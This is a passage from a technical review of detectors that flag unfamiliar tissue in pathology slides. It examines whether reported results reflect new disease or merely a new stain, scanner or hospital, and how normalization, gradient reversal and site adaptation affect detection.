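| All 118 unseen types | 2,132 | 92.6% | 28.0% | 74.9% | 71.2% |

This is the strongest evidence that ZIO can recognize new tissue. Although the tumors all come from the same organ and collection, the TITAN version reached 92.6% across all the unseen types. At the 95% threshold, however, it would accept about 600 of the 2,132 unseen slides, and the CONCH version would accept about 1,500. Kahya and colleagues suggest that separate patches lack the wider tissue context needed to tell similar brain tumors apart. TITAN also differs in its training and scoring rule, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from context.

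### What has the encoder already seen?

The GTEx lung slides used as unfamiliar tissue in ZIO's test may have been part of TITAN's pretraining, even though ZIO's developers excluded them from its prototypes. Ding and colleagues pretrained TITAN on 335,645 slides from 20 organs, drawn from their own hospitals and from GTEx. They also used GTEx pathology notes to train it to relate images to text, and those notes may have named the very conditions ZIO was supposed to flag as unfamiliar. TCGA, the source of the "familiar" lung cancers in that test, wasn't among the pretraining sources.

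IHC wasn't new to TITAN either, since 9.1% of its pretraining slides were IHC. According to the survey *A new era in computational pathology*, CONCH was trained on material covering 350 cancer subtypes and several stains, and UNI, the network used for the best variational-autoencoder results, was trained on 100,426 slides. Pretraining collections this broad probably included many of the supposedly unseen tumors.

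This is an advantage for many clinical uses. The two-label lung classifier has no correct label for small-cell carcinoma, whether or not TITAN was trained on slides of it. Training on such slides may help TITAN represent the cancer distinctly, which makes it easier to flag.

The results are weaker evidence about diseases that are also missing from pretraining. TITAN might place such a tumor far from every prototype, or it might represent the tumor much like the most similar cancer in its pretraining data. Testing this would require pretraining a foundation model with a tumor type removed from both the images and the text. An easier test would compare how well ZIO flags each tumor type with how many slides of that type appeared in pretraining. If detection fell steadily as the number of slides approached zero, the published averages would overstate detection of the rarest diseases.

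## Can the scores tell new tissue from a new stain or scanner?

Several detectors have separated unseen tumors from familiar ones with high AUROCs, but in many of those tests the unseen tumors also came from a different laboratory. Thagaard and colleagues took their squamous carcinomas from one hospital and their familiar slides from another. In one test of ZIO, Kahya and colleagues used IHC slides as familiar and H&E slides as unfamiliar, so the stain changed along with the tissue. A high AUROC in such tests could reflect the tissue, the way laboratories prepared the slides, or both.

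### The comparison that matters

Separating the effect of new tissue from that of a new stain or scanner requires at least three groups of slides: familiar tissue from the laboratory that supplied the training slides (the home laboratory), the same diagnoses from another laboratory or scanner, and new tissue from the home laboratory. A fourth group, new tissue from the other laboratory or scanner, completes a two-by-two table of tissue type and slide source.

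Suppose a detector's novelty score depends only on which laboratory a slide came from, with every slide from the home laboratory scoring 0 and every other slide scoring 1.

| | Home laboratory | Other laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tissue | 0 | 1 |
| New tissue | 0 | 1 |

A detector whose scores depend only on which laboratory a slide came from can reach an AUROC of 100% without having learned anything about tissue. This happens when all the familiar slides come from the home laboratory and all the new tissue comes from the other laboratory, because every new slide then scores higher than every familiar slide. If the new tissue also comes from the home laboratory, every pair of new and familiar slides ties and the AUROC is 50%.

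Detectors usually respond both to new tissue and to a new stain or scanner. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and new tissue raises the average score by 1 while a new laboratory raises it by 3.

| Slides to flag | Familiar slides | Detector that recognizes only the laboratory | Detector that responds to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tissue, other laboratory | Home laboratory | 100% | 99.8% |
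| New tissue, home laboratory | Home laboratory | 50% | 76% |
| New tissue, home laboratory | Other laboratory | 0% | 8% |

A hospital needs the comparison in the bottom row because it shows whether an unseen tumor ranks above a familiar tumor with an unfamiliar stain. Published studies leave out this comparison more often than any other.

Pooling all the slides doesn't solve the problem unless the familiar and new tissue have the same mix of laboratories. If 90% of the familiar slides come from the home laboratory and 90% of the new tissue comes from elsewhere, a detector that distinguishes only between the home laboratory and others still reaches an AUROC of 0.90.

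Many studies include only part of the design. Oh and colleagues, for example, did not rank held-out tissue against altered images of familiar tissue. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) uses the Camelyon lymph node patches from five hospitals, but every patch shows either tumor or normal tissue.

### Lymph nodes from Toulouse and Dijon

An early lymphoma study had slides for all three groups. In *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish follicular lymphoma from follicular hyperplasia, a benign lymph node reaction that can look very similar. They measured uncertainty as the variance of repeated predictions made with Monte Carlo dropout.

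With a separate threshold for each diagnosis, rejecting the most uncertain 23% of familiar slides left no errors.

The researchers then deliberately biased the experiment by using training and validation slides only from their own hospital in Toulouse. The networks reached an AUROC of 100% on the validation slides, but only 63% to 69%, depending on the image resolution, on a test set that included slides from Dijon. The paper names only one scanner for the whole collection, so the drop probably came from how the Dijon slides were prepared and stained.

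A dropout variance threshold of 0.03 rejected at most 10% of the Toulouse predictions and more than 50% of the Dijon ones. Dropout therefore responded to the change of laboratory, and the model was unreliable on the Dijon slides, so rejecting many of its predictions there was justified. But the Dijon predictions that passed the threshold were no more accurate than the test set as a whole, so passing was no reason to trust them more.

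The low AUROC is hard to interpret. All the hyperplasia slides in the study came from Toulouse, and according to the methods section, the 24 Dijon test slides were follicular lymphomas. An AUROC needs both diagnoses, so this one presumably compares lymphomas from Dijon with benign nodes from Toulouse. If so, it shows that the model failed to recognize lymphoma in Dijon's slides, but not how it would label a benign node from Dijon.

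To test the network on new tissue, Syrykh and colleagues used 65 slides of other small B-cell lymphomas, including chronic lymphocytic leukemia, mantle cell lymphoma and marginal zone lymphoma. These were also diagnosed in Toulouse, so this test avoids the change of hospital that affects many other tests. The network still classified every slide as follicular lymphoma or hyperplasia, but the variance was generally higher than on familiar slides.

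The researchers published this result only as overlapping curves, without an AUROC or a rejection rate. They also seem to have used a network trained on slides from both hospitals, not the one trained on Toulouse alone. Readers therefore can't compare the sizes of the two effects. Running the 65 slides through the Toulouse-only network with the same threshold of 0.03 would have completed the three-group test.

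### A new hospital and an uncommon cancer subtype

*Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, by Pocevičiūtė and colleagues (2022), used the same networks for both kinds of change. The researchers trained five networks to find breast cancer metastases in lymph node slides from two Dutch centers, then tested them on 114 slides from a hospital in Sweden.

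The comparison within the Swedish slides was between two subtypes of breast cancer. Ductal carcinoma accounts for about 70% of cases and lobular carcinoma for about 10%. Lobular carcinoma spreads through tissue in less obvious patterns, which makes it harder for pathologists to find. Each test set combined 3,480 tumor patches of one subtype with the same 3,480 healthy patches.

The table gives results when the networks label a patch "tumor" at a probability of 50% or more. The last two columns show how often a randomly chosen wrong prediction was more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one.

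| Test patches | Accuracy of one network | Errors found by one network (AUROC) | Errors found by ensemble (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch centers | 91.4% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Swedish hospital | 91.8% | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| Swedish hospital, ductal | 93.9% | 82.9% | 84.2% |
| Swedish hospital, lobular | 82.3% | 66.3% | 67.8% |

The change of tissue harmed these networks much more than the change of hospital. Testing on data from Sweden left the accuracy almost unchanged and lowered the ensemble's AUROC by less than 3 points. Switching from ductal to lobular carcinoma within the same hospital lowered the accuracy by almost 12 points and the AUROC by more than 16.

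The healthy patches are the same in both sets, so all the additional errors must be lobular tumor patches that the network labeled as normal. The difference in accuracy amounts to about 800 patches, or almost a quarter of the lobular tumor patches. Uncertainty was thus least useful where the network made the most mistakes. Lowering the cutoff for calling a patch "tumor" to a probability of 10% raised accuracy on the lobular set to 85.4%, but the ensemble's AUROC for finding errors fell to 59.3%.

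Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also compared several ways to turn the five predictions into one uncertainty score. At the Swedish hospital, they found that only a score based on how close the average probability is to 50% consistently beat a single network, while entropy did worse. But with two labels, both scores must rank patches in the same order, so their AUROCs should be equal. They match to three decimal places on the Dutch patches but are 79.1% and 76.6% on the Swedish patches. At least one of the Swedish figures is probably wrong, so the ranking of scores at the new hospital is unreliable.

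This study comes close to the three-group design, but it measures how well uncertainty identifies errors, not whether unfamiliar tissue receives higher scores. "Tumor" is still the correct label for lobular carcinoma, and the Dutch training slides may have included some. The lobular patches came from only 14 slides. Even so, the results show why a detector that responds mainly to differences between hospitals could mislead users. It would flag Swedish slides that the network handles well and might give no extra warning about the lobular tumors that the network misses.

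### Ten groups of tumor images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, testing 24 novelty scores on medical images. Its pathology benchmark uses the MIDOG collection of 503 H&E images, which covers seven tumor types in ten groups called domains. A convolutional network, ResNet-50, classifies each small crop of an image as a dividing cell, a look-alike or neither. The researchers trained it only on domain 1a, which contains breast cancers from a hospital in Utrecht, all digitized with one scanner.

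The other domains fill the rest of the two-by-two table. According to *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection*, the breast cancers in 1b and 1c come from the same hospital as the familiar images but were scanned on two other scanners. The supplement to *OpenMIBOOD* reports that domains 5 and 7 have the same institute, scanner type and staining protocol as the familiar images. *Metric discordance under MIDOG++ domain shift* (2026) lists which tumors are human and which are canine.

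| Images | Tissue | Difference from the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Domain 1a | Human breast cancer | None |
| Domains 1b and 1c | Human breast cancer | Scanner |
| Domains 5 and 7 | Human neuroendocrine tumor and melanoma | Tumor type |
| Domains 2, 3, 4, 6a and 6b | Canine lung cancer, lymphosarcoma, mast cell tumor and soft tissue sarcoma | Tumor type, species, and scanner or staining |
| Far cases | Cervical cells with a silver-based stain, and breast cells from needle samples with a Pap stain | Stain and sample preparation, and sometimes organ |

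Gutbrod and colleagues classify 1b and 1c as shifted but familiar, and domains 2 to 7 as near cases. Their headline average for near cases combines two domains in which only the tumor changed with five in which the species and the scanner or staining also changed. The results differ when these groups are separated. The table shows average AUROCs against domain 1a, calculated from the published results for each domain.

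| Scores | New scanner only | New tumor only | Canine tumors | Far cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance over many layers (MDSEns) | 99.2% | 72.6% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Five other feature-based scores | 56.8% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 85.0% |
| Nine scores that combine features and outputs | 54.1% | 57.6% | 57.0% | 81.0% |
| Nine scores that use only outputs | 52.9% | 56.5% | 55.5% | 79.4% |

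MDSEns had by far the best near-case average, 91.8%, but it detected new scanners almost perfectly and new human tumors only moderately well. A threshold that catches 95% of the crops from either new scanner would also flag less than 4% of the familiar crops. A threshold that catches 95% of the new tumor crops would flag 84% of the familiar crops for neuroendocrine tumors and 87% for melanoma.

The other 23 scores responded only weakly to either change. For 16 of the 24 scores, the AUROC was higher for a new tumor than for a new scanner, as a hospital would want, but the differences were small. The largest was about 10 points, for RankFeat, with 58.0% for a new tumor and 48.2% for a new scanner. RankFeat removes the strongest pattern from the network's features before computing the output. It was no better than guessing on the canine tumors, so it isn't a convincing solution. ViM, the best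 score for held-out tissue in the experiments of Oh and colleagues, had a lower AUROC for a new tumor (56.3%) than for a new scanner (59.7%).

### Why one detector responds to scanners

MDSEns computes the Mahalanobis distance at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum. Early layers detect edges and colors, while later layers represent the features the network uses to predict its labels. A different scanner changes the edges and colors in every crop, so early layers respond strongly to it. Gutbrod and colleagues explain the results this way and mark the performance of MDSEns as potentially misleading.

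The choice of weights may have made the problem worse. Logistic regression sets them using validation images of both familiar and near cases, so MDSEns, unlike most of the other scores, learns from examples of what it should flag. In five of the seven near domains, those examples also differed from the familiar images in scanner or staining, so a weight that helped to recognize a scanner would have seemed to help recognize new tissue. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) repeated this kind of tuning in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* and found that it favors early layers on MIDOG but later layers on everyday photographs.

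Relative Mahalanobis distance, one of the five other feature-based scores, takes nearly the opposite approach. It subtracts the distance to the center of all familiar images, M₀, from the distance to the nearest class center:

RM(x) = min over c of M_c(x) − M₀(x)

If a new scanner adds 16 to both distances, the change cancels out. The score was indeed insensitive to the scanners in this benchmark, with an average AUROC of 49.5%. But it reached only 55.5% on the two human tumors, so it also lost most of the useful signal.

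### If a new scanner counts as familiar

Yang and colleagues argued that a benchmark should count shifted images with correct labels as familiar. Gutbrod and colleagues decided against merging domains 1b and 1c with 1a, preferring to measure novelty detection and generalization separately. They note that medical training data are often too limited for a model to generalize well, so detecting the shift itself is useful.

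They therefore published no merged result, but their figures limit what it could be. Take one crop from a new tumor, one from a new scanner and one familiar crop. If the new tumor outscores the new scanner, then either the new tumor outscores the familiar crop, or the familiar crop outscores the new scanner. Over all such combinations, this gives

AUROC(tumor over scanner) ≤ AUROC(tumor over familiar) + [100% − AUROC(scanner over familiar)]

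For MDSEns, the neuroendocrine tumor and the scanner in domain 1c, the limit is 71.5% + 0.2% = 71.7%, but the true value is probably far lower. If the scores in every domain followed bell curves of equal width, a new human tumor would score higher than a breast cancer from a new scanner in only 1% to 6% of pairs. Counting 1a, 1b and 1c equally as familiar would then reduce the average AUROC for the two human tumors from 72.6% to about 26%, which means the detector would usually rank familiar tissue as more novel than new tissue.

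Merging would probably make little difference to the 18 scores that use the network's outputs, since they hardly change with the scanner. They would still perform close to chance.

Whether the alarms about 1b and 1c are false also depends on how well the classifier works on those images. Gutbrod and colleagues report an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 81.9% on familiar crops, but give none for the two new scanners. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that changes in appearance range from harmless ones to artifacts that make the task impossible, and that a detector should catch those artifacts. If accuracy fell sharply on 1c, flagging its crops would be sensible, but it would still not help a pathologist find an unseen tumor.

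### What a single cell can reveal

The benchmark may make new tumors look harder to detect than they would be in practice. Each crop is 50 pixels wide, or 11.5 μm at 0.23 μm per pixel, which is roughly the width of one cell. The crop shows the color and sharpness that a scanner produces but not how the cells form glands or sheets, which often distinguishes one tumor type from another. Even a pathologist would probably have trouble telling melanoma from breast cancer using only these crops. A detector that works on larger patches or whole slides has more evidence about tissue, so the weak results on domains 5 and 7 may not apply to it.

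The new tumors also require no new labels, since a dividing cell keeps its label in any tumor. The test therefore shows whether a score responds to an unfamiliar tumor type, but not whether it responds to tissue that none of the available labels fits.

The familiar test set contains only 251 crops from five slides, so differences of a few percentage points between scores could easily come from which five patients were sampled. The difference between 99.2% and 72.6% for MDSEns is much too large to explain that way.

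### Newer detectors on the same images

*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) used this benchmark to test Mahalanobis distance on three general-purpose models that had learned from images and captions, without training them further on pathology.

Their method leaves out the directions in which familiar images hardly vary. A variance near zero can magnify noise in the Mahalanobis distance. With a variance of 0.0001, for example, a deviation of 0.02 adds 0.02²/0.0001 = 4 to the squared distance, as much as two standard deviations along a main direction.

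| Distance | Near cases, lowest of three models (AUROC) | Near cases, highest of three models (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 60.0% | 75.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8% | 88.1% |
| Mahalanobis without low-variance directions | 81.8% | 88.7% |

Removing directions improved the result by about one point at most. The choice of features seems to matter much more. On the same domains, Mahalanobis distance reached only 63.2% when computed on the last layer of the network that Gutbrod and colleagues trained. A network trained to recognize dividing cells may discard information about tumor type that a general-purpose model keeps.

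A general-purpose model may also keep information about the scanner, as Di Salvo and colleagues' results on MIDOG suggest. Bolluyt and Comaniciu left out domains 1b and 1c and reported one average for all the near domains, so we can't tell from their results whether their detector has the same problem.

Krumpl and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of early layers without tuning on unfamiliar images. They join features from early and late layers into one list and find the main directions of variation in familiar images. Their score is the Mahalanobis distance along those directions multiplied by the squared length of the part of the features that lies outside them. On MIDOG it reached an average AUROC of 92.0% over near cases, far cases and unrelated images such as everyday photographs, compared with 96.9% for MDSEns and 78.1% for Mahalanobis distance on the last layer.

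Since their detector never sees examples from other scanners, it can't learn to favor scanner differences as MDSEns could. But its early-layer features still contain those differences, and an average that includes photographs is weak evidence of how well it detects melanoma. MIDOG already contains new tumors from the familiar type of scanner (domains 5 and 7) and familiar tumors from new scanners (1b and 1c), so researchers could settle the question without new slides by ranking the two groups' scores against each other.

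## Can a detector be made to ignore stain and scanner?

The detector with the best results on new tissue in the MIDOG benchmark was even better at detecting new scanners. Developers can try to remove this unwanted response by recoloring the images, changing how the network learns, or adapting the network to slides from the new site. Any of these steps can also remove what makes an unseen disease recognizable.

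### Matching colors to a reference

Stain normalization recolors every image to resemble a reference slide. The simpler of two classical methods, Reinhard normalization, matches the average and spread of each color channel:

new value = (old value − image average) / image spread × reference spread + reference average

Macenko normalization works with the dyes instead:

1. Convert every pixel to optical density in the red, green and blue channels.
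2. Find the plane that contains most of the variation among these values.
3. Estimate the stain vectors of hematoxylin and eosin within that plane.
4. Calculate how much of each dye every pixel contains.
5. Rebuild the image from these amounts, using the reference slide's stain vectors.

Reinhard's formula treats a dark stain and dark tissue the same way. Suppose the reference has an average brightness of 70. A patch of familiar tissue from a laboratory that stains heavily averages 50. A patch of an unseen tumor from the home laboratory also averages 50, because it is full of dark nuclei. If the reference and both patches have the same spread of brightness, the formula adds 20 to every pixel in both patches. This corrects the familiar patch but makes the tumor as pale as ordinary tissue. A detector could then recognize the tumor only by the shape and arrangement of its cells.

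Calculating the averages over a whole slide protects a small tumor, because the tumor barely changes them, but it doesn't protect a lymphoma that fills the lymph node.

Macenko normalization can also distort natural pigments. Its plane describes two dyes, so a brown pigment that lies partly outside the plane loses some of its color. This matters for pseudomelanosis coli, the brown discoloration that the Berlin biopsy detector missed, because color is its main sign.

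### Varying the colors during training

Stain augmentation varies the colors of the training images and leaves new slides unchanged. One version separates each training image into hematoxylin and eosin, randomly changes the amount of each, and converts the result back to color. Each label then appears with many colors, so the network learns to rely less on any one of them.

In *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (2019), Tellez, Litjens and colleagues compared the two approaches on four classification tasks. They trained 760 networks on slides from one Dutch hospital and tested them on nine external datasets. The table gives the AUROC for three of those datasets. The prostate slides came from the training hospital but were made with a different stain and scanner.

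| Normalization | Changes to training images | Lymph nodes, Utrecht | Colorectal tissue | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rotation and mirroring | 40.6% | 55.6% | 63.1% |
| Macenko | Rotation and mirroring | 90.2% | 90.3% | 75.3% |
| None | Stain augmentation | 96.8% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Macenko | Stain augmentation | 94.8% | 97.0% | 81.6% |
| Grayscale | Brightness and contrast | 96.1% | 97.2% | 93.9% |

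Normalization helped a lot when the training colors did not vary, but stain augmentation without normalization ranked first overall. Neither of the two classical normalizers in the study ranked above converting the images to grayscale. Tellez and colleagues suggest that these normalizers can hide useful features. Macenko normalization also took almost two hours for a slide of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels.

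These results favor augmentation for classifiers, but the study didn't test novelty detection. If the reference features include recolored copies of the training images, augmentation might affect a distance score much as training slides from many laboratories do. The score could then be less sensitive to new stains, as intended, but also more likely to miss tumors that differ mainly in color.

### Do foundation models still benefit from normalization?

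Foundation models have usually been trained on many stains already, and the evidence on whether normalization helps them is mixed. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) tested UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow under three changes of data source. Normalization raised Virchow's accuracy from 78.1% to 87.9% in one case, but lowered UNI's from 72.2% to 58.9% in another.

*How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) found a more consistent benefit from normalization for models trained on images and text. Their performance was 2% to 12% lower on original colorectal patches than on Macenko-normalized patches from the same slides. The study attributes this to the models' mostly normalized training data. Normalization therefore seems most useful when it makes a new slide look more like the model's training images.

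Normalization still helps smaller networks. In *SemaNorm*, Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026) trained a conventional network on lymph node patches from three hospitals and tested it on patches from another. Accuracy was 78.1% without normalization, 85.7% with Macenko normalization and 91.6% with SemaNorm, which learns to restore the original colors of artificially recolored patches and is penalized for changing the nuclei or the patch's representation in a foundation model.

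Chattoraj and colleagues compared UNI's representations before and after normalization and found a cosine similarity of 0.952 for Macenko and 0.988 for SemaNorm. They interpret SemaNorm's higher score as better preservation of meaning. But a normalizer that did nothing would score 1, and if the original representation contains information about the stain, removing that information should lower the similarity. A separate program could match 88% of nuclei before and after normalization with Macenko and 94% with SemaNorm, which is clearer evidence that the tissue was preserved.

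In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) trained models to give matching outputs for two differently stained copies of the same image. Their method raised the AUROC of a frozen foundation model from 92.3% to 93.4% on five artificial "laboratories" that they created by recoloring one public dataset. On 150 patients from other institutions, every method they tested fell to about chance. Those patients' images had a different magnification, and Hua and Zhou attribute the failure to the change of scale rather than the stain, so a network that ignores color can still fail on a different scanner setting.

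### Training against the hospital label

Gradient reversal removes site information from the features themselves. One classifier learns to predict the disease from the features, and another learns to predict the hospital. Training improves both classifiers, but it changes the features in the direction that makes the hospital harder to predict. In effect, the features minimize

disease loss − λ · hospital loss

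where λ sets how strongly training suppresses the hospital signal.

Suppose strengthening a feature would lower the disease loss by 0.2 and the hospital loss by 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the total loss changes by −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.1, so training weakens the feature even though it helps with diagnosis. A feature that matters only for an unseen disease doesn't lower the disease loss at all, so any link to the hospital pushes training to weaken it.

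*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025) applied gradient reversal to frozen foundation models. The data were breast cancer patches from 20 slides at each of four TCGA hospitals, and the two disease labels were ductal and lobular carcinoma. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the hospital and the disease.

| Model | Hospital, before | Hospital, after | Disease, before | Disease, after |
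|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 96% | 51% | 98% | 97% |
| Virchow | 91% | 49% | 98% | 97% |
| TITAN | 82% | 55% | 98% | 98% |
| Phikon-v2 | 99% | 76% | 95% | 94% |

The loss on the two known cancers was small, but Zhang kept only patches that another model, CONCH, had matched to the slide's diagnosis with more than 80% confidence. This left out ambiguous tissue, where lost detail would probably matter most. Zhang also does not describe training a new classifier to identify the hospital from the finished features. A new classifier might recover some of the signal that the original one could no longer use.

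Gradient reversal is riskier when hospital and disease are correlated. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) warns that removing site information can then also remove information about the label. This is a concern in TCGA, where many institutions supplied only one type of cancer. Scanner labels may be safer if every scanner has digitized every diagnosis. *Adaptive Learning Strategies for Mitotic Figure Classification in MIDOG2025 Challenge* (2025) uses gradient reversal with scanner labels to recognize dividing cells.

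### PatchLens

*PatchLens*, the Duke system for gastrointestinal slides, builds gradient reversal into an anomaly detector. Its slides cover eight diagnostic categories, including normal tissue. After removing artifacts, the system works in four steps:

1. UNI2-h converts each patch into a representation.
2. An encoder trained with gradient reversal suppresses signals that identify the individual slide.
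3. Several decoders, each trained for a different diagnostic category, try to reconstruct the representation.
4. The system converts each decoder's error into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average in a validation set, and combines the z-scores.

The last step uses Stouffer's method:

Z = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_k) / √k

If four decoders have z-scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the combined score is 8/2 = 4. The formula assumes the scores are independent, but all the decoders reconstruct the same patch, so their errors are probably correlated. A combined score of 4 would then be weaker evidence than the same score from independent decoders.

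Suppressing information about the slide is also more drastic than suppressing information about the hospital. Each slide has one diagnosis, so features that didn't reveal which slide a patch came from couldn't reveal the slide's diagnosis either. The method can therefore work only if it removes just part of the slide information.

According to the abstract, PatchLens performed about as well as supervised multiple instance learning and highlighted cancerous tissue and intestinal metaplasia, a change in the type of cells lining the stomach. The abstract doesn't report the effect of gradient reversal separately from that of the other steps. Some decoders also learn from diseased tissue, so finding abnormal patches doesn't show that PatchLens can recognize a disease absent from training.

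### Adapting to a new site

A hospital that installs a detector usually has many unlabeled slides of its own. *SOoD* (Bozorgtabar, Vray and colleagues, 2021) used such images to adapt a detector of unseen colorectal tissue. The labeled categories came from two public collections, with Kather-19 (also called NCT-CRC) representing the original site and Kather-16 the new one.

The two collections share seven tissue categories after some merging. Kather-16 also contains complex stroma, connective tissue mixed with other cells such as immune cells, which served as the unseen class. SOoD works as follows:

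1. A generative network recolors the original images in the style of the new site.
2. The main network learns to assign different versions of an image, including the recolored one, to the same clusters. Each of its 16 clusters has a typical representation called a prototype.
3. The network assigns unlabeled images from the new site to these clusters and selects the ones with low entropy.
4. Further training lowers the entropy of the selected images, which moves them closer to the prototypes.
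5. The novelty score of a test image is the negative of its average cosine similarity to the ten most similar adaptation images from the new site.

About 80% of the recolored training images met the entropy limit of 1.07. With natural logarithms, an image split 70%, 20% and 10% among three clusters has an entropy of 0.80 and passes. An even split among three clusters has an entropy of 1.10 and just fails.

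The test set contained 438 images of complex stroma and 441 of familiar tissue, all from Kather-16, so a difference in stain between the collections couldn't separate the two groups. The table gives the AUROC before and after the entropy step, including for two other novelty scores.

| Novelty score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 68.8% | 83.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 79.1% | 92.4% |
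| Ten most similar images | 88.4% | 92.8% |

Recoloring mattered too. Without the recolored images, the last row would be 84.0% before the entropy step and 85.9% after it.

This is direct evidence that a detector can adapt to a new collection and still recognize a held-out tissue type. However, Bozorgtabar and colleagues left complex stroma out of the 3,500 adaptation images from the new site. A hospital couldn't do the same with unlabeled slides, because it wouldn't know which ones showed an unseen disease.

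The score uses only ten neighbors, so ten images of the unseen tissue among the 3,500 (0.3%) could make later images of that tissue look familiar. If those ten images also had low entropy, the further training would pull them toward the familiar clusters.

### What if the adaptation images contain unseen classes?

Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024) measured this problem on everyday photographs in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*. They adapted a ten-class model to a stream of corrupted images, half of which showed house numbers that fit none of the classes. TENT, a standard method that lowers the entropy of the model's prediction for every image, reduced the AUROC for detecting the house numbers from 77.9% to 65.4% and slightly reduced accuracy on the known classes. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025)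 also found that TENT narrows the gap between the scores of known and unknown classes.

Gao and colleagues' remedy compares images with class prototypes from the original model to estimate which ones are familiar. It lowers the entropy of images that seem familiar and raises it for the rest. The AUROC rose to 92.3%.

The remedy depends on separating most of the unknown images before adaptation begins. House numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles in the familiar classes, but a rare lymphoma may look much like a common one. If the original model places that lymphoma near a familiar prototype, the method will make it look even more familiar. A clinical stream would contain far fewer unseen cases than this experiment. That might reduce the damage, but it would make the unseen group harder to identify.

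### Removing folds, blur and ink first

A separate quality check can remove damaged patches before the detector computes a novelty score. In *Equipping Computational Pathology Systems with Artifact Processing Pipelines* (2024), Kanwal, Khoraminia and colleagues trained one network for each of five problems: blur, folds, air bubbles, damaged tissue and irrelevant blood. Their combined system had a sensitivity of 97.9% and an F1 score of 86.2% on unseen data.

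*DiffusionQC* needs fewer annotations because it learns mainly from clean tissue. The basic version trained on 63,000 artifact-free patches. An enhanced version added 400 patches with artifacts and learned to separate them from the clean ones. The developers compared both versions with GrandQC on 24 slides. GrandQC was trained on 420 slides on which people had outlined the artifacts.

| Measure | GrandQC | DiffusionQC, basic | DiffusionQC, enhanced |
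|---|---|---|---|
| Blur found | 83.8% | 89.9% | 95.3% |
| Pen marks found | 97.0% | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| Folds found | 72.9% | 62.8% | 72.3% |
| Air bubbles found | 88.4% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Precision, all artifacts | 67.1% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| F1 score, all artifacts | 76.2% | 75.0% | 78.4% |

The enhanced version had the best F1 score but missed nearly all air bubbles. About 30% of the area it marked was not a labeled artifact. Some of that area was ink outside the tissue, which the annotators hadn't outlined, so the true precision was probably higher.

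As with the filter in PatchLens, the most serious error is to discard an unseen disease as an artifact. DiffusionQC's developers acknowledge that it may flag uncommon tissue. A network trained on examples of folds should be less likely to do so. With either method, a laboratory can limit the risk by showing pathologists what the filter removed. Kanwal and colleagues' system produces a map of the artifacts and reports how much of the slide each kind covers.

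### How much sensitivity does invariance cost?

Correcting for the scanner removes more of a disease's signal when the disease and the scanner change the representation in similar ways. Suppose a correction removes the direction in which a new scanner shifts the representation of familiar tissue. If a tumor shifts the representation by a distance d, at an angle θ to that direction, the shift that remains after the correction is d · sin θ.

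| Slide | Angle to scanner direction | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tumor, new scanner | 0° | 4 | 0 |
| Unseen tumor with different structure | 90° | 4 | 4 |
| Unseen tumor with different structure and color | 30° | 4 | 2 |
| Unseen tumor with different color only | 0° | 4 | 0 |

The detector can't rank any of the unseen tumors above the familiar one before the correction, but it ranks two of them correctly afterward. However, the tumor with a distance of 2 is now closer to the ordinary variation among familiar slides, and the detector can't find the tumor that differs only in color.

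Measuring how much a correction harms the detection of unseen tissue requires scoring the same tissue with and without it. Gao and colleagues made this comparison for adaptation and found a large drop in detection, but they used photographs. Bozorgtabar and colleagues made it on tissue and found that detection improved when the unseen class was kept out of the adaptation images. Tellez, Zhang, Chattoraj, Hua and their co-workers measured performance only on known labels, so their results don't show whether an unseen disease became harder to detect.

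There are indirect signs that stain normalization also removes some information about disease. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) found that Macenko normalization made representations less specific to individual slides, as intended, but also, to a smaller degree, less specific to diseases.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports a similar problem. After models were trained for invariance, their performance on TCGA-uniform, a benchmark of TCGA patches, fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points in those 20. The experiments can't show whether performance fell because the models stopped using hospital signatures as a shortcut or because they lost real information about the tissue.

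Some detectors depend on sensitivity to color. In *Test Time Transform Prediction for Open Set Histopathological Image Recognition*, Galdran, Hewitt and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify colorectal tissue and also to identify which adjustment, such as a change in hue or contrast, had been applied to the image. At test time the images are not adjusted, and the method flags tissue as unfamiliar when the network has low confidence about the adjustment. In one held-out test on NCT-CRC, the method reached an AUROC of 92.4%, compared with 84.5% for Monte Carlo dropout. When muscle was also unseen, it reached 83.3%, slightly below dropout's 84.9%.

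A network trained to ignore color couldn't perform this task. But the method may miss some new stains, because the network might confidently classify a stronger stain as an adjustment it has learned, and the tissue would then be labeled familiar. Galdran and colleagues didn't test the method on slides from another laboratory.

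## What happens when a detector flags slides in a clinic?

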